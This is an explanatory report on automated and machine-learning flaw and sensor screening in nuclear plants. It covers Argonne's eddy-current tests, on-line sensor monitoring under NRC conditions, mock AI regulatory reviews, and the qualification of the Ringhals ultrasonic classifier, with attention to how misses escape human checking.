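Argonne adjusted the Zetec program's settings on a small group of tubes, then ran it on bobbin recordings from the whole mock-up. At the support plates, a common setup with a single rule set missed 23 flaws and made 49 false calls. Adding more rule sets reduced the misses to 12 but raised the false calls to 93. The human teams' combined detection rate fell between those of the two setups, and its gap from each was fairly small compared with the spread among the teams.

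In the open stretches, the program with either one or two rule sets outperformed the teams' combined result. Adding the second rule set improved detection only slightly and raised false calls from 81 to 175. At the tubesheet, the program flagged more than 30 per cent of the unflawed sections, and Argonne did not calculate a detection rate.

Argonne's report for the NRC concludes that automated screening can match or beat manual analysis if the plant tolerates more false calls. The comparison may slightly overstate the software's performance, because Argonne had tuned it on tubes from the same mock-up. The detection rate fell measurably when Argonne raised one reporting threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 volts and another from 0.5 to 0.7, as a plant might do to cope with noisy data.

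Most of the misses were faint signals or cracks hidden by the stronger signal from a dent. But the program also missed some signals that a person could see plainly, including one from a crack whose phase fell outside the permitted range. In the open stretches, nearly all the strong signals that the program missed came from intergranular attack, a form of corrosion that spreads along the metal's grain boundaries and produces unpredictable signals. Argonne found no settings that detected it reliably, though the human teams had easily detected intergranular attack more than 40 per cent of the way through the wall. The mock-up contained only 13 examples, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that people and rule-based programs tend to miss different flaws.

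Software can also miss a flaw if it mislabels a support plate or the plate has moved, because it then applies the wrong rules to that stretch of tube. If two neighbouring regions do not meet, the software never examines the gap between them. Argonne says plant experience suggests that incomplete coverage may have contributed to real misses, even where the detection rules were well tuned.

### What a second reader adds

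A second reader helps only with the flaws that the first one missed. The share that both miss is the first reader's miss rate multiplied by the second reader's miss rate on those same flaws. Suppose that each reader misses 20 per cent of all flaws. The share that gets past both then depends on how their errors are related:

| Relation between the two readers | Flaws missed by both |
|---|---:|
| Fully independent errors | 4% |
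| Each finds every flaw in an easy half and independently misses 40% of a hard half | 8% |
| Same algorithm and settings | 20% |

The middle row is probably more realistic than the top one, even for two analysts who never speak to each other, because a faint crack in a dent is hard for anyone to detect.

Argonne's support plate results illustrate the bottom row. The larger setup included the single rule set, so it would flag everything the single rule set flagged. A plant that used the two as its primary and secondary readers would have missed 12 flaws, the same number as with the larger setup alone. The two readers would agree on most tubes, but their agreement would not be additional evidence that a tube was sound.

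Buying programs from two suppliers does not necessarily solve this, because under industry guidelines they may not count as independent if they detect signals in similar ways. The intergranular attack results suggest that a person and a program are likely to be more independent of each other than two similar programs. Neither arrangement helps if the probe missed the flaw, since both readers work from the same recording.

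### Flaws missed at plants

Modern Power Systems' *NRC urges review of bobbin coil data* reports that the primary and secondary analyses both missed several cracks on the outside of tubes at Comanche Peak 1 in Texas, during an outage to find the source of a leak. The NRC said the flaws were found "fortuitously", because the operator had done a more comprehensive examination. It urged other plants to review their analysis procedures, training and process controls, but did not require it. The case is evidence about the limits of double reading and does not concern automation in particular.

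The NRC has also issued at least two notices on automated analysis. The first was NRC's *Loose part detection and computerized eddy current data analysis in steam generators* (2004). The second, dated 3 February 2010 and listed in the index NRC's *Information Notices* (2010), covers the management of loose parts and automated eddy current analysis. Loose parts are stray objects that can rub against a tube and wear it away. They can end up in unexpected places, which is a problem for a program whose rules depend on location.

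### What the industry guidelines require

By August 2010 the NRC was asking the industry how plants adjusted software that had already passed a generic test, and whether each plant's own test was as rigorous as the generic one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American industry, responded with slides summarising Revision 7 of EPRI's steam generator guidelines (NEI, 2010). The full rules are not public. A draft of that revision, EPRI's *Pressurized Water Reactor Steam Generator Examination Guidelines* (2006), was released without its proprietary content and has no text under its heading for automated data analysis.

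The slides and Argonne's account give the main requirements:

- **Generic test:** The software must show a detection rate of at least 80 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, for every category of flaw in a shared database. The testers record false calls, but these do not affect the result.
- **Plant test:** The software must also pass on data representing the plant's own conditions, without an analyst adding, deleting or changing any result.
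- **Mode of use:** Qualification covers only the mode tested, which may be detection only, interactive or fully automated.
- **Changes:** The plant must control revisions to the algorithms, and an independent qualified analyst must review and approve changes to the settings.
- **Two programs:** If software replaces both analysts, the two systems should be independent. If they are not, a person must review the data manually.

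The confidence requirement makes the generic test stricter than an 80 per cent detection rate suggests. By the usual statistical calculation, a program must find 11 of 11 flaws, or 17 of 18, to show that rate with 90 per cent confidence. It can miss some flaws and still pass if the sample is large enough, whereas a single miss ends the attempt in the process EPRI proposed for ultrasonic models.

False calls do not count in the generic test, so a supplier can pass with very sensitive settings. The plant then has to deal with the false calls these settings produce, which gives it a reason to raise the thresholds. The plant test and the independent review are the main protection against raising them too far.

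The records are better than Appendix B alone would guarantee. For each technique, a specification sheet gives the thresholds and rules that the software applies to each region of the tube. The Zetec program's results list the tube, the location and size of each signal, a code for the analyst and the name of the data file. A tube with no flags gets a single line for no detected degradation. An investigator could use the original recording and the specification sheet to rerun the analysis and find out why the program had passed a cracked tube.

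EPRI revised the guidelines six times between 1981 and 2002, so some details have probably changed since Revision 7. In July 2010 an industry committee was already working on rules for fully automated systems. It started with the idea of two teams with two software systems, and planned to address one team's manual review of the size and type of flaws.

Revision 7 already recommended that at least one human team review how the programs had characterised signals. The team reviews only what the programs flagged, so it has no reason to open the recording of a tube that both programs passed. Argonne advised plants to keep some manual analysis, especially where software replaces both analysts, because people may notice flaws whose signals do not fit the software's rules.

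## Monitoring of instruments and equipment

The sensors that protect a reactor measure pressures, water levels, flows and temperatures, and they have to work whenever the plant runs. Over months they can drift, reading slightly too high or too low. If a reactor should trip when a water level falls to 20 per cent, a sensor that reads 2 points too high delays the trip until the true level is 18 per cent.

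Plants allow for some sensor drift when they choose the trip set point, and technicians calibrate the sensors to keep drift within that allowance. They feed each sensor known inputs across its whole range and adjust it if the outputs fall outside preset limits. American plants have traditionally done this for every safety-related sensor once per refuelling cycle, whether or not it had drifted. The work exposes technicians to radiation and can leave a good sensor miscalibrated. On-line monitoring can reduce this work. Software compares each reading with a prediction while the plant runs, so technicians can concentrate on the sensors whose readings differ from the predictions.

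### From prediction to alert

Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) describes how such a system works. Engineers select historical data from a period when the sensors were properly calibrated and the plant went through its normal range of conditions. The software learns from these data how the readings move together. In use, it predicts what each sensor should read and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. A healthy sensor's residual stays close to zero at any power level and in any season, so the software issues an alert when a residual leaves its usual range. Unlike a crack classifier, the model needs no examples of faults, which is an advantage in an industry where faults are rare.

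In an invented example, four sensors, A to D, measure the water level in one steam generator as a percentage of their range. In the normal data, B reads 2 points above A and C, and D reads 2 points below them. A very simple model would predict B by averaging A and C and adding 2.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | B minus average of all four | Predicted B | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
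| Normal | 50 | 52 | 50 | 48 | +2.00 | 52 | 0 |
| Water level rises by 4 | 54 | 56 | 54 | 52 | +2.00 | 56 | 0 |
| B has drifted down by 1 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 48 | +1.25 | 52 | −1 |
| B has drifted down by 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | +0.50 | 52 | −2 |

A real change in level moves all four readings, so the residual stays at zero. When B drifts, the residual grows, and with a limit of 1.5 points the software would issue an alert in the last row. Someone who compared B with the plain average would conclude the opposite, because B gets closer to the average as it fails.

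Westinghouse tested several methods on real data from four level transmitters (sensors that send their measurements as electrical signals) on a steam generator. One transmitter had drifted. Its reading moved towards the simple average, which made it appear healthier, while the trained model's prediction stayed accurate and exposed the drift. This is a single event presented by a supplier, so it is evidence that the method can work, but not of how often it does.

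Many systems also avoid reacting to a single noisy reading. The Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), which EPRI chose for its trials, applies a sequential probability ratio test to the residuals. After each new reading, the test compares how likely the recent residuals would be if the sensor had drifted with how likely they would be if it were healthy. The test gives a result only when the ratio of these likelihoods crosses an upper or lower limit.

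### How wrong the prediction can be

A residual of 2 points does not prove that the sensor has drifted by 2 points, because the prediction also has errors. Some of the error is random scatter and some is bias, a tendency to predict too high or too low. A common way to combine them is to take twice the square root of the sum of their squares. If the scatter (one standard deviation) is 0.3 points and the bias is 0.4 points, the prediction could plausibly be wrong by 2 × √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 1 point.

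Suppose the plant's set point calculation assumes no more than 2.5 points of drift. A cautious engineer would subtract the 1 point of prediction error and set the alert limit at 1.5, as in the example. A less accurate model would need a tighter limit, so technicians would check more sensors that are working properly. This calculation also depends on the plant running much as it did in the training data. If the operator replaces a pump and the relationship between the readings changes, engineers won't know the model's bias until they check it again.

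The NRC expected plants to apply for permission to use on-line monitoring methods and hired University of Tennessee researchers to help its reviewers. Their three-volume series, NUREG/CR-6895, covers the available techniques and their uncertainty, the theory behind them, and limiting cases. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (Hines, Garvey and colleagues, 2008) covers the theory, and *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension* (Hines, 2009) gives an overview of the series. The series is still used as a precedent. In 2025, Dennis presented the NRC working group's guidance options and listed the series among the earlier evaluations of machine learning that inform reviews of modern AI.

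### Fourteen conditions

The other precedent Dennis listed is a safety evaluation that the NRC issued on 24 July 2000. EPRI had asked the agency to accept on-line monitoring as a reason to calibrate safety-related sensors less often. The NRC agreed to the concept, but it did not review or endorse either of the two algorithms EPRI had described, and left the choice of algorithm to the user.

The staff identified four inherent deficiencies in on-line monitoring. It checks a sensor only at the point where the plant is operating, which is usually not the trip set point. It compares the sensor's reading with an estimate, which is less accurate than the known input a technician would apply. The estimate is not traceable to a national measurement standard. Technicians also get fewer chances to inspect the instrument.

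A plant would need a licence amendment, and its application would have to address whichever of 14 requirements applied. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints them in full. In short, the licensee must:

1. show that the deficiencies have an insignificant effect on safety, and put bounds on every uncertainty in the prediction;
2. exclude sensors that always read near the top or bottom of their range in normal operation, unless it can justify including them;
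3. use an algorithm that can tell a real change in the plant from a drifting sensor and can cope with noise, or achieve the same through administrative controls;
4. for sensors outside EPRI's drift study, base the allowance for checking only one point on their own history, or show that they perform at least as well as a similar sensor in the study;
5. calculate the limits of three zones ("acceptable", "needs calibration" and "inoperable") consistently with the plant's method for trip set points;
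6. set the "acceptable" limit so that there is high confidence (95 per cent probability at 95 per cent confidence) that drift stays within the set point calculation;
7. hold sensors waiting for calibration to that same standard;
8. put the "inoperable" limit in the Technical Specifications, the operating rules attached to the plant's licence;
9. make sure that all alarm and deviation limits satisfy the safety analysis;
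10. maintain defence in depth against instrument failure, meaning several layers of protection;
11. keep the monitoring equipment isolated from, and independent of, the safety instruments;
12. apply Appendix B to the design, the calculations and the evaluation of results, and verify and validate the software;
13. control the hardware as measuring and test equipment, and control changes to the software and algorithm;
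14. test every function with simulated signals of known accuracy before first use and before each scheduled check.

The NRC exempted the software from Appendix B's calibration rule but required a test on known inputs before every scheduled check, which would be at least four times a year under EPRI's plan. Both decisions are relevant to how the rule might apply to a trained model.

EPRI disagreed with one condition, arguing in its 2002 guidance that the "inoperable" limit belonged in a plant procedure and need not appear in the Technical Specifications. The placement matters because a licensee needs the NRC's approval to change its Technical Specifications.

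### Checking the sensors that raise no alert

Technicians still do much of the work under the scheme. Every fuel cycle, they calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant set, as well as any the software has flagged. They calibrate each sensor in a set of four within four cycles, and no sensor may go longer than eight years without calibration. The plant also formally checks the monitoring results every quarter. Operators still compare redundant readings each shift, and the existing tests continue for the rest of the instrument channel. EPRI estimated that a typical four-loop Westinghouse plant would have to calibrate at least 23 of 67 suitable channels per cycle.

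When the software does raise an alert, a person can verify it unusually well. An operator can compare the suspect reading with its neighbours, and a technician can then apply a known pressure and find out whether the sensor was wrong. A false call costs one unnecessary calibration. If the software raises no alert, the operator has nothing to question, and there are several ways in which a faulty sensor can produce a residual of zero:

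- **Drift in proportion to the reading.** A sensor that reads 4 per cent too high is wrong by only 0.2 points at 5 per cent of its range, but by 3.2 points at 80 per cent. A containment pressure sensor normally sits near the bottom of its range and would have to be accurate much higher up in an accident.
- **A frozen output.** If a sensor sticks at 52 while the true level stays at 52, its reading matches the prediction until the level changes.
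- **Shared drift.** If all four sensors in the example drift down by 2 points together, the predictions drift with them.

EPRI studied about 6,700 calibrations from 18 plants and found no frozen transmitters and no tendency for redundant transmitters to drift as a group. Its representatives told the NRC that no type of failure could remain undetected. But the NRC staff thought individual plants could have many more troublesome cases than the report listed, and called it prudent to evaluate each instrument for failures that the software could not detect.

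The calibration rota is the main human check on sensors that the software has passed. With four redundant sensors and a two-year fuel cycle, technicians calibrate one sensor per cycle. If all four share a fault, technicians should find it at the next calibration, within two years, as they would have under the old practice. If only one sensor has a fault and the software cannot detect it, the wait for calibration may be as long as eight years. It would average four years, compared with one year when technicians calibrated every sensor each cycle. The longer wait is more tolerable because the other three sensors still work.

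Ordinary drift is probably much more common than either of these, and a quarterly check finds it sooner than a calibration every two years. The NRC therefore accepted EPRI's argument that on-line monitoring gives higher overall assurance that the instruments work. Its conditions also address the weakest cases by normally keeping sensors at the ends of their range on the old calibration schedule. A plant that adopts flagged-only review of ultrasonic data could apply the same idea by having an analyst read a different part of the unflagged data at every outage.

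### Slow adoption

EPRI had encouraging results from trials at several plants and anticipated "substantial progress" in the coming years. Change came slowly for safety-related sensors in the United States. Years after the evaluation, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* still described American practice as periodic calibration in which technicians isolate the instruments and sometimes remove them. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Digital Twins*, likewise described time-based preventive maintenance as part of the American framework. Both reports describe general practice, and individual plants may have changed sooner.

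The need for a licence amendment probably discouraged some plants, especially since they could get much of the benefit without one. Muhlheim and colleagues expect little or no regulatory restriction on monitoring equipment that is not safety-significant, and EPRI found that a system could cover several hundred sensors that are not safety-related. By 2000, the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina had monitored instruments this way for eight years.

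Interest in the safety-related use continued. NRC staff drafted an evaluation of a later proposal from Analysis and Measurement Services, a company that had supported EPRI's case in 2000. Britain's Sizewell B has also worked with the method. *The Sizewell B experience*, published in Nuclear Engineering International, advises anyone introducing the method to start by quantifying the added uncertainty to the regulator's satisfaction.

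The same approach works for machinery if the model predicts, for example, a pump's vibration or bearing temperature. NRC rules require plants to monitor how effective their maintenance is and to test safety-related pumps and valves periodically. In a study for the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined how continuous monitoring, including machine learning, could help plants meet the testing rules. NRC staff have also tried the technique on the pumps that circulate water through boiling water reactors (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, 2025). Standby pumps are harder to monitor this way because they run only during tests and emergencies and produce almost no data in between. A lack of alerts is therefore very weak evidence that a standby pump would start.

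### A mock application to the NRC

The 2000 evaluation covered sensor accuracy. Newer tools also try to identify which part of a system has failed. To find out how the NRC might review one, Argonne National Laboratory wrote a mock safety submission and Sandia National Laboratories developed a framework for evaluating it (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*).

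The submission concerned a purification system at an Argonne test facility for sodium-cooled reactors. The system's main component is a cold trap, which cools the liquid sodium so that dissolved impurities crystallise and stay behind. The monitoring tool contains a physics-based model of the system, which its developers calibrated on training data. The tool treats divergences between the measurements and the model as symptoms. It then ranks the possible component and sensor faults by combining these symptoms with how likely each fault was beforehand (its prior probability).

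The priors can greatly change the answer. Suppose a symptom is nine times as likely with a blocked cold trap as with a failed temperature sensor, and there are no other explanations. If engineers consider the two faults equally common, the tool gives the blockage a probability of 90 per cent. If they consider sensor failures nine times as common as blockages, that probability is 50 per cent. An operator who saw only the ranking could not tell how much of it came from the data rather than the priors.

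Sandia's framework has two steps. A checklist first establishes whether the submission is ready for review, with levels from "not addressed" to "comprehensive". Reviewers then assess the system's performance, its robustness, its transparency, its security and its usability, which includes the danger that people misread the output or trust it too much. The questions they would send back to the applicant fall into three groups:

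- **Development:** how the developers divided the data for training, tuning and testing, how the tool did on the test data, and how they verified the physics.
- **Behaviour:** how accuracy varies with each input, and what happens when the plant removes a faulty sensor.
- **Use:** what performance the tool must reach before deployment, whether its stated uncertainty is correct, who or what decides that a sensor is faulty, when the model needs recalibration, how the tool fits into maintenance procedures, and how the licensee chose the alert threshold and the priors.

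None of these questions is directly about how the plant would discover a fault the tool had missed, though the one about the threshold comes close.

Vilim and colleagues warn that the best-performing model may not make the safest system. They leave it to future work to determine how accurate a model must be, based on how its accuracy affects safety. The NRC was able to set such a requirement in 2000 because the set point calculation already included a figure for tolerable drift. A tool that ranks faults has no such figure, so reviewers know what to ask but don't yet know what score is good enough. Vilim's team presented a draft of its full report in March 2026, according to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

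### RegLab's mock safety case

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, ran a similar exercise in its RegLab project, in which regulators, plant operators and technology developers work together through a hypothetical use of a new technology. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 participants from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025 for the first cycle. They considered an AI system that monitors real-time data from many sensors for departures from normal behaviour. The system was meant to detect faults early, manage changing risk, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

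The last of these aims makes a miss much more serious. If the AI only adds an early warning, a miss leaves the plant no worse off than before, as long as nobody has dropped an existing check. But if operators run the plant closer to a limit because the AI has reported no problem, the plant has less safety margin if the AI has missed one.

*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They agreed that AI should be as explainable as possible, with justifications that people can measure and audit, but that explainability alone is not enough where the safety consequences are high. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods. They also wanted tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions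 it was trained on.

A separate physics model offers some protection against misses, because it can raise its own alert while the AI reports nothing.

Participants thought that the industry's long experience of how operators make decisions could be a basis for setting expectations of AI. They worried that staff would lose skills, and wanted nuclear workers to become expert in the tools they use. The published accounts do not describe a split between regulators and industry over human checking. Access to live plant data was less settled. Participants saw it as useful to both operators and regulators, but thought it could also shift legal responsibility. For example, a regulator that can see the same readings as the operator might have to explain why it did not step in.

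The technical justification for such a system also remained unresolved. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists recommended next steps, including standards for verifying AI and clearer limits on where plants may use it. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) reports that a second workshop, held in Korea in May 2026, compared human-supervised with fully autonomous AI agents for maintenance planning.

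## Ringhals and the first qualified ultrasonic screening tool

At Ringhals, a Swedish nuclear plant run by Vattenfall, a trained classifier went through formal qualification and then helped to inspect real vessel heads, whereas Argonne's mock submission and the RegLab workshops involved no working reactor. *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), describes this as the first use of machine learning in a qualified ultrasonic inspection and dates it to 3 June 2025. *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia* (Virkkunen, 2025) dates it to May. Iikka Virkkunen is chief executive of Trueflaw, the Finnish company that developed the tool with EPRI.

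The fullest published account also comes from a developer, EPRI. It is an article on Ringhals in EPRI's own magazine, EPRI Journal, and it quotes two EPRI employees but no Swedish analyst, examiner or regulator.

### Ninety minutes for each tube

Analysts read vessel head data in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimated in a report for the NRC that one tube takes about 90 minutes to read in a single sitting, according to EPRI Journal. For a head with 60 to 80 tubes, that is 90 to 120 hours of concentrated reading, nearly all of it on harmless data. An independent second reading would double the total.

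The usual remedies for fatigue and distraction, such as a second reader and uninterrupted sessions, take time that plant operators are reluctant to give up during an outage. According to EPRI, reading the data with its tool takes two minutes per tube and less than three hours for a whole head.

Vattenfall wanted to shorten its outages by cutting the hours analysts spent reading data, which meant they had to stop reading most of it.

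### A model built from few real cracks

Trueflaw developed the model in 2020 for what Virkkunen calls an extremely difficult inspection. The virtual flaws in its training data made up for a shortage of real ones. A developer typically makes a virtual flaw by altering the echo of a known flaw and inserting it into a recording of flaw-free metal.

EPRI reported in 2022 that the real flaws in the training data were all axial, meaning they ran along the tube. The model learned about circumferential cracks, which run around the tube, from virtual examples. These cracks are a particular concern because one that grows far enough could sever the tube.

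A technician copies the recording to a small computer on site, and the data never leave the plant. EPRI expected the computer to take less than a minute to produce a report that analysts can read in a web browser. The vessel head model flags a short stretch of data but does not show which echo triggered the flag, so the analyst has to find the echo and judge it.

EPRI tried the tool at American plants in 2022 and 2023, separately from the official inspections. In the first trial, the team initially ran the model on data from the plant's previous outage. It flagged about 5 per cent of the data, and the analysis took four hours instead of an estimated three days. But a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes kept triggering flags. The team retrained the model on site with three of the plant's own files, which cut the flag rate to 2 per cent, and used benchmark data to confirm that detection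 had not got worse. Across the field trials the rate averaged about 3 per cent, according to EPRI Journal, even though the developers had tuned the model to favour detection over a low flag rate.

The team could retrain the model just before an inspection because the official result did not depend on it. If a qualified, frozen model keeps flagging a harmless feature of a plant, the analysts must put up with the extra flags until the developers qualify a new version.

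### The Swedish route to acceptance

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) requires plants to inspect reactor pressure vessels with systems "qualified to reliably detect, characterise and size defects". The rule appears in the Swedish nuclear power companies' *Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2021), where NDE stands for nondestructive examination. An independent body must supervise and assess the qualification, and SSM must approve that body. At Ringhals it was the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC), whose own rules are in Hjern (2022), in *Qualification Process*. Under the two documents, a new method normally goes through these steps:

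1. The licensee works out the smallest crack that the inspection must find, called the detection target. It calculates the largest crack the part can safely tolerate, then subtracts the growth expected before the next inspection and often a margin for measurement error. If a part could tolerate a crack 8 mm deep, with 3 mm of growth and 1 mm of error, the target would be 4 mm.
2. An accredited inspection company writes the procedure and a technical justification, which sets out the evidence that the method works. The inspection company at Ringhals was Wesdyne.
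3. SQC reviews both documents and watches the company apply the procedure to open test blocks, whose flaws the inspectors are allowed to know about. There are usually at least ten flaws, and the procedure must detect every one that is as large as the target or larger.
4. SQC tests the analysts on blind blocks, whose flaws it keeps secret. With ten or more flaws, an analyst must find at least 80 per cent and may not miss any that is as deep as the part can tolerate. False calls may not exceed 20 per cent of the number of flaws.
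5. SQC issues certificates. An analyst's certificate lasts five years, while a procedure's has no time limit as long as nothing significant changes.
6. After an inspection, a separate accredited body certifies that the plant used a qualified system and covered the required scope.

An analyst can therefore pass after missing two flaws out of ten, if neither is deep enough to be dangerous. A procedure has no such allowance, so when analysts review only the data the model flags, the model must meet a stricter standard than they do.

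Ringhals had no test blocks, so EPRI shipped blocks that its Materials Reliability Program had made in the United States. The Swedish examiners evaluated them and approved their use. An open trial came first, then a blind one in which the model had to identify every known flaw before the analysts could review any data. It did, and the analysts then received the flagged areas and access to the complete dataset. "Everybody who took the test ended up passing with the AI," Leif Esp, an EPRI programme manager who worked with Vattenfall, told EPRI Journal.

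The analysts at Ringhals could look beyond the flagged regions if they were suspicious, whereas in the test EPRI had proposed in 2022, the candidate would review only those regions. EPRI Journal does not report whether any of the analysts looked elsewhere or found anything by doing so.

It also does not give the number of flaws in the blocks. If there were ten, finding all of them would show with 90 per cent confidence that the model detects at least 79 per cent of such flaws. That figure assumes the test flaws are a random sample, but examiners deliberately include difficult ones, so the true rate for ordinary flaws could well be higher.

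EPRI had already run the model on more than five times the data that an American procedure qualification requires. The model flagged every flawed region, including those with circumferential cracks. It also flagged between 13 and 59 per cent of the data, which EPRI attributed to the large number of flaws in the samples. Because the model flagged so much of the data, this result is somewhat weaker evidence than the same detection rate would be if it had flagged only 3 per cent.

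### What ENIQ asks of machine learning

According to EPRI, Ringhals led qualification through ENIQ's framework. ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13 adapts that framework to trained models and generally treats a frozen model like any other inspection software. However, the technical justification for a trained model has to rely more on experiments, whereas the physics of an echo can justify a written rule, such as a minimum echo height.

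The data should cover the flaws that the inspection is meant to find and include representative harmless signals. Developers should disclose any simulated or artificially altered data. ENIQ distinguishes between the datasets used to train the model, monitor the training and carry out the final evaluation. It regards their independence from one another as an important influence on performance.

The technical justification should identify the algorithm, the ways it might fail, the software version and how revisions are controlled. It should give suitable performance measures and the confidence in them. It should also show that the model has not overfitted. An overfitted model does well on the data used in development but fails on new flaws. Cross-validation is one way to see how much the results depend on the choice of examples. Developers train the model several times and hold back a different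 part of the data each time.

ENIQ recommends a single blind trial in place of separate open and blind ones, because the operator has less influence on the result. The trial may include flaws smaller than the target, to show how much margin the model has. The worst-case flaw for a human inspector is usually a crack with a faint echo. ENIQ extends the idea to models, for which the worst case may also be a type of flaw that was rare in the training data, even if its echo is clear. Real circumferential cracks would be an obvious example for the vessel head model.

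A second copy of the model may keep learning from new inspection data, but a plant may not use that copy's results until it has been qualified as the next version. SQC's rules require a new qualification when evaluation criteria change. Retraining changes a model's criteria, so it would probably require a new qualification.

Ringhals kept two separate trials, one of them blind. ENIQ wants a blind trial so that the test is independent of the model's development. This was a concern at Ringhals because EPRI had both helped to develop the model and supplied the test blocks. Swedish rules provide a substantial safeguard by requiring SQC to keep the details of blind flaws secret. But the model had trained on recordings from open practice blocks. If the test blocks resembled these more than they resembled the vessel heads at Ringhals, the trial would have been easier than the real inspection. EPRI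 Journal does not discuss this possibility.

The fifth issue of ENIQ's general methodology came out in April 2026, after the Ringhals outages. It adds Recommended Practice 13 to its list of guidance and a section on how to set up a qualification body, but has no separate requirements for machine learning. It says that plants should always submit technical changes to the qualification body. If experience on site contradicts the qualification evidence, someone should analyse the consequences and update the file.

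ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it does not describe the decision steps in full detail, because the result could then depend too much on the expert who applies it. Nobody can write out a deep-learning model's decision steps that fully. A frozen model meets the purpose of the rule because it gives the same answer whoever runs it, but a reader of the procedure still can't tell why the model did not flag a particular echo.

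### Who read the unflagged data

Vattenfall planned from the start to have the model screen all the data before the analysts saw it, which Esp called "kind of an aggressive first step". The analysts were more cautious and read everything themselves for the first several days. In the second outage, the utility relied on the tool from the beginning, and Esp said the AI-aided examination took less time overall.

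The other accounts do not mention an initial full review. EPRI's 2025 slides state that in the June outage a Level III technician, the highest grade of certified inspector, reviewed the areas the AI had flagged rather than all the data. ASNT likewise describes experts reviewing the highlighted areas and making the final decisions.

The likeliest explanation is that the qualified procedure required people to read only the flagged areas, and that the analysts read the rest as an extra precaution until they were satisfied. Vattenfall's plan points the same way. On that reading, the published accounts support the following:

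| Stage | Human reading of unflagged data |
|---|---|
| Blind trial | Analysts had access to it; how much they read is not public |
| First days of the first outage | Analysts read all of it |
| Rest of the first outage | Full reading probably stopped, on a date that is not public |
| Second outage | Probably no systematic reading; analysts could presumably still open any recording |

EPRI Journal does not mention any sample audit of unflagged data in the second outage or any rule for returning to full review if something went wrong.

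Hjern lists the qualification records that SQC must keep under the Swedish system, including the technical justification, the inspection procedure, the trial data and results, the certificates and any deviations. The file is confidential. For the inspection itself, the licensee gives the accredited inspection body the results, the scope and any deviations from the plan.

Neither set of records has to show how much unflagged data a person opened. In its first American trial, EPRI recorded the reason for every flag so the team could learn from it, but said a typical analysis would not need this much detail. EPRI Journal does not describe the records from Ringhals. If a crack were found later, an investigator could rerun the frozen model to see whether it had flagged the crack, but might not be able to tell whether an analyst had looked at that part of the tube.

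### What the regulator approved

EPRI Journal describes the Ringhals tool as the first use of AI in a nuclear power plant to require regulatory approval. This is true in that Swedish regulations required the qualification, but SQC issued it, not the regulator, SSM.

Under the Swedish nuclear power companies' scheme, SSM approves the qualification body, SQC, reviews and approves its detailed technical instructions, and hears appeals against its decisions. SQC must also inform SSM if it withdraws a certificate. The scheme has no step in which SSM examines each new procedure, and EPRI Journal does not report that SSM examined the model. SSM therefore seems to have approved the qualification system rather than the tool, which SQC judged.

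Analysts may not have needed anyone's permission to stop reviewing all the data. An inspection company must tell SQC about changes to the equipment, the procedure or the tasks of its personnel, and SQC then decides whether further qualification is needed. If the procedure already allowed analysts to read only the flagged areas, they could stop reading the rest without changing the procedure.

According to EPRI, American plants can use the tool without qualification if it only provides a backup check on the official inspection. An inspection vendor would need to qualify a procedure before the tool could replace part of the official reading. Research slides for the NRC in June 2025 described machine learning as nearly able to pass the American tests for vessel heads. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists AI-assisted vessel head inspections, a qualification protocol for AI, and human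 factors among the topics of a technical meeting in January 2026.

### Did the analysts have good reason to stop?

The analysts based their confidence on earlier tests as well as a few days' experience. The model had found every flaw in a blind trial and done well in two American field trials, which Virkkunen says involved a different company and a plant from a different manufacturer. It had also flagged all the cracks in recordings from an American plant where inspectors had overlooked or misjudged them in several successive inspections. If the qualification was sound, the full review was optional and the analysts could reasonably drop it.

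Virkkunen reports that the inspection company Dekra has also used a similar tool outside the nuclear industry, on hollow axles, since 2019, and that its inspectors look only at the places the tool marks. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but it doesn't show how many cracks are missed.

During the days of full review, analysts would probably have noticed if the model had ignored the weld interfaces and mechanical marks that they usually stop to examine, or if Ringhals's equipment had caused many false calls. They therefore had good reason to conclude that the model worked on the plant's data much as it had in the trials.

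But they learned very little about how often it misses cracks, because a miss can only occur where there is a crack. EPRI Journal does not report any cracks in the Ringhals vessel heads. If there were none, even a model that could not detect cracks at all would have had no misses for the analysts to find. If there were two, a model that misses one crack in ten would still have had an 81 per cent chance of catching both. (Trust in a tool also tends to grow as people use it without seeing errors, which a later section covers.)

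Under ENIQ's methodology, field experience can become the most important part of a technical justification, but only if it is validated and free of bias from experts' impressions. Validation may involve cutting up the part to see what is in the metal. The analysts' confidence at Ringhals, at least as EPRI Journal reports it, was such an impression.

According to EPRI Journal, Ringhals used the tool at two units in two consecutive outages, so the second inspection was probably on a different vessel head. If so, analysts relied on the model from the first day of that inspection, although nobody had compared its flags with a full human reading of that head.

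The qualification gave Vattenfall fairly good grounds for relying on the model to find the kinds of crack in the test blocks. The initial full review added some assurance that the tool suited the plant's data, but almost none that it would find unfamiliar cracks. Analysts stopped reading the unflagged data, although a human reading would be most useful for finding those cracks.

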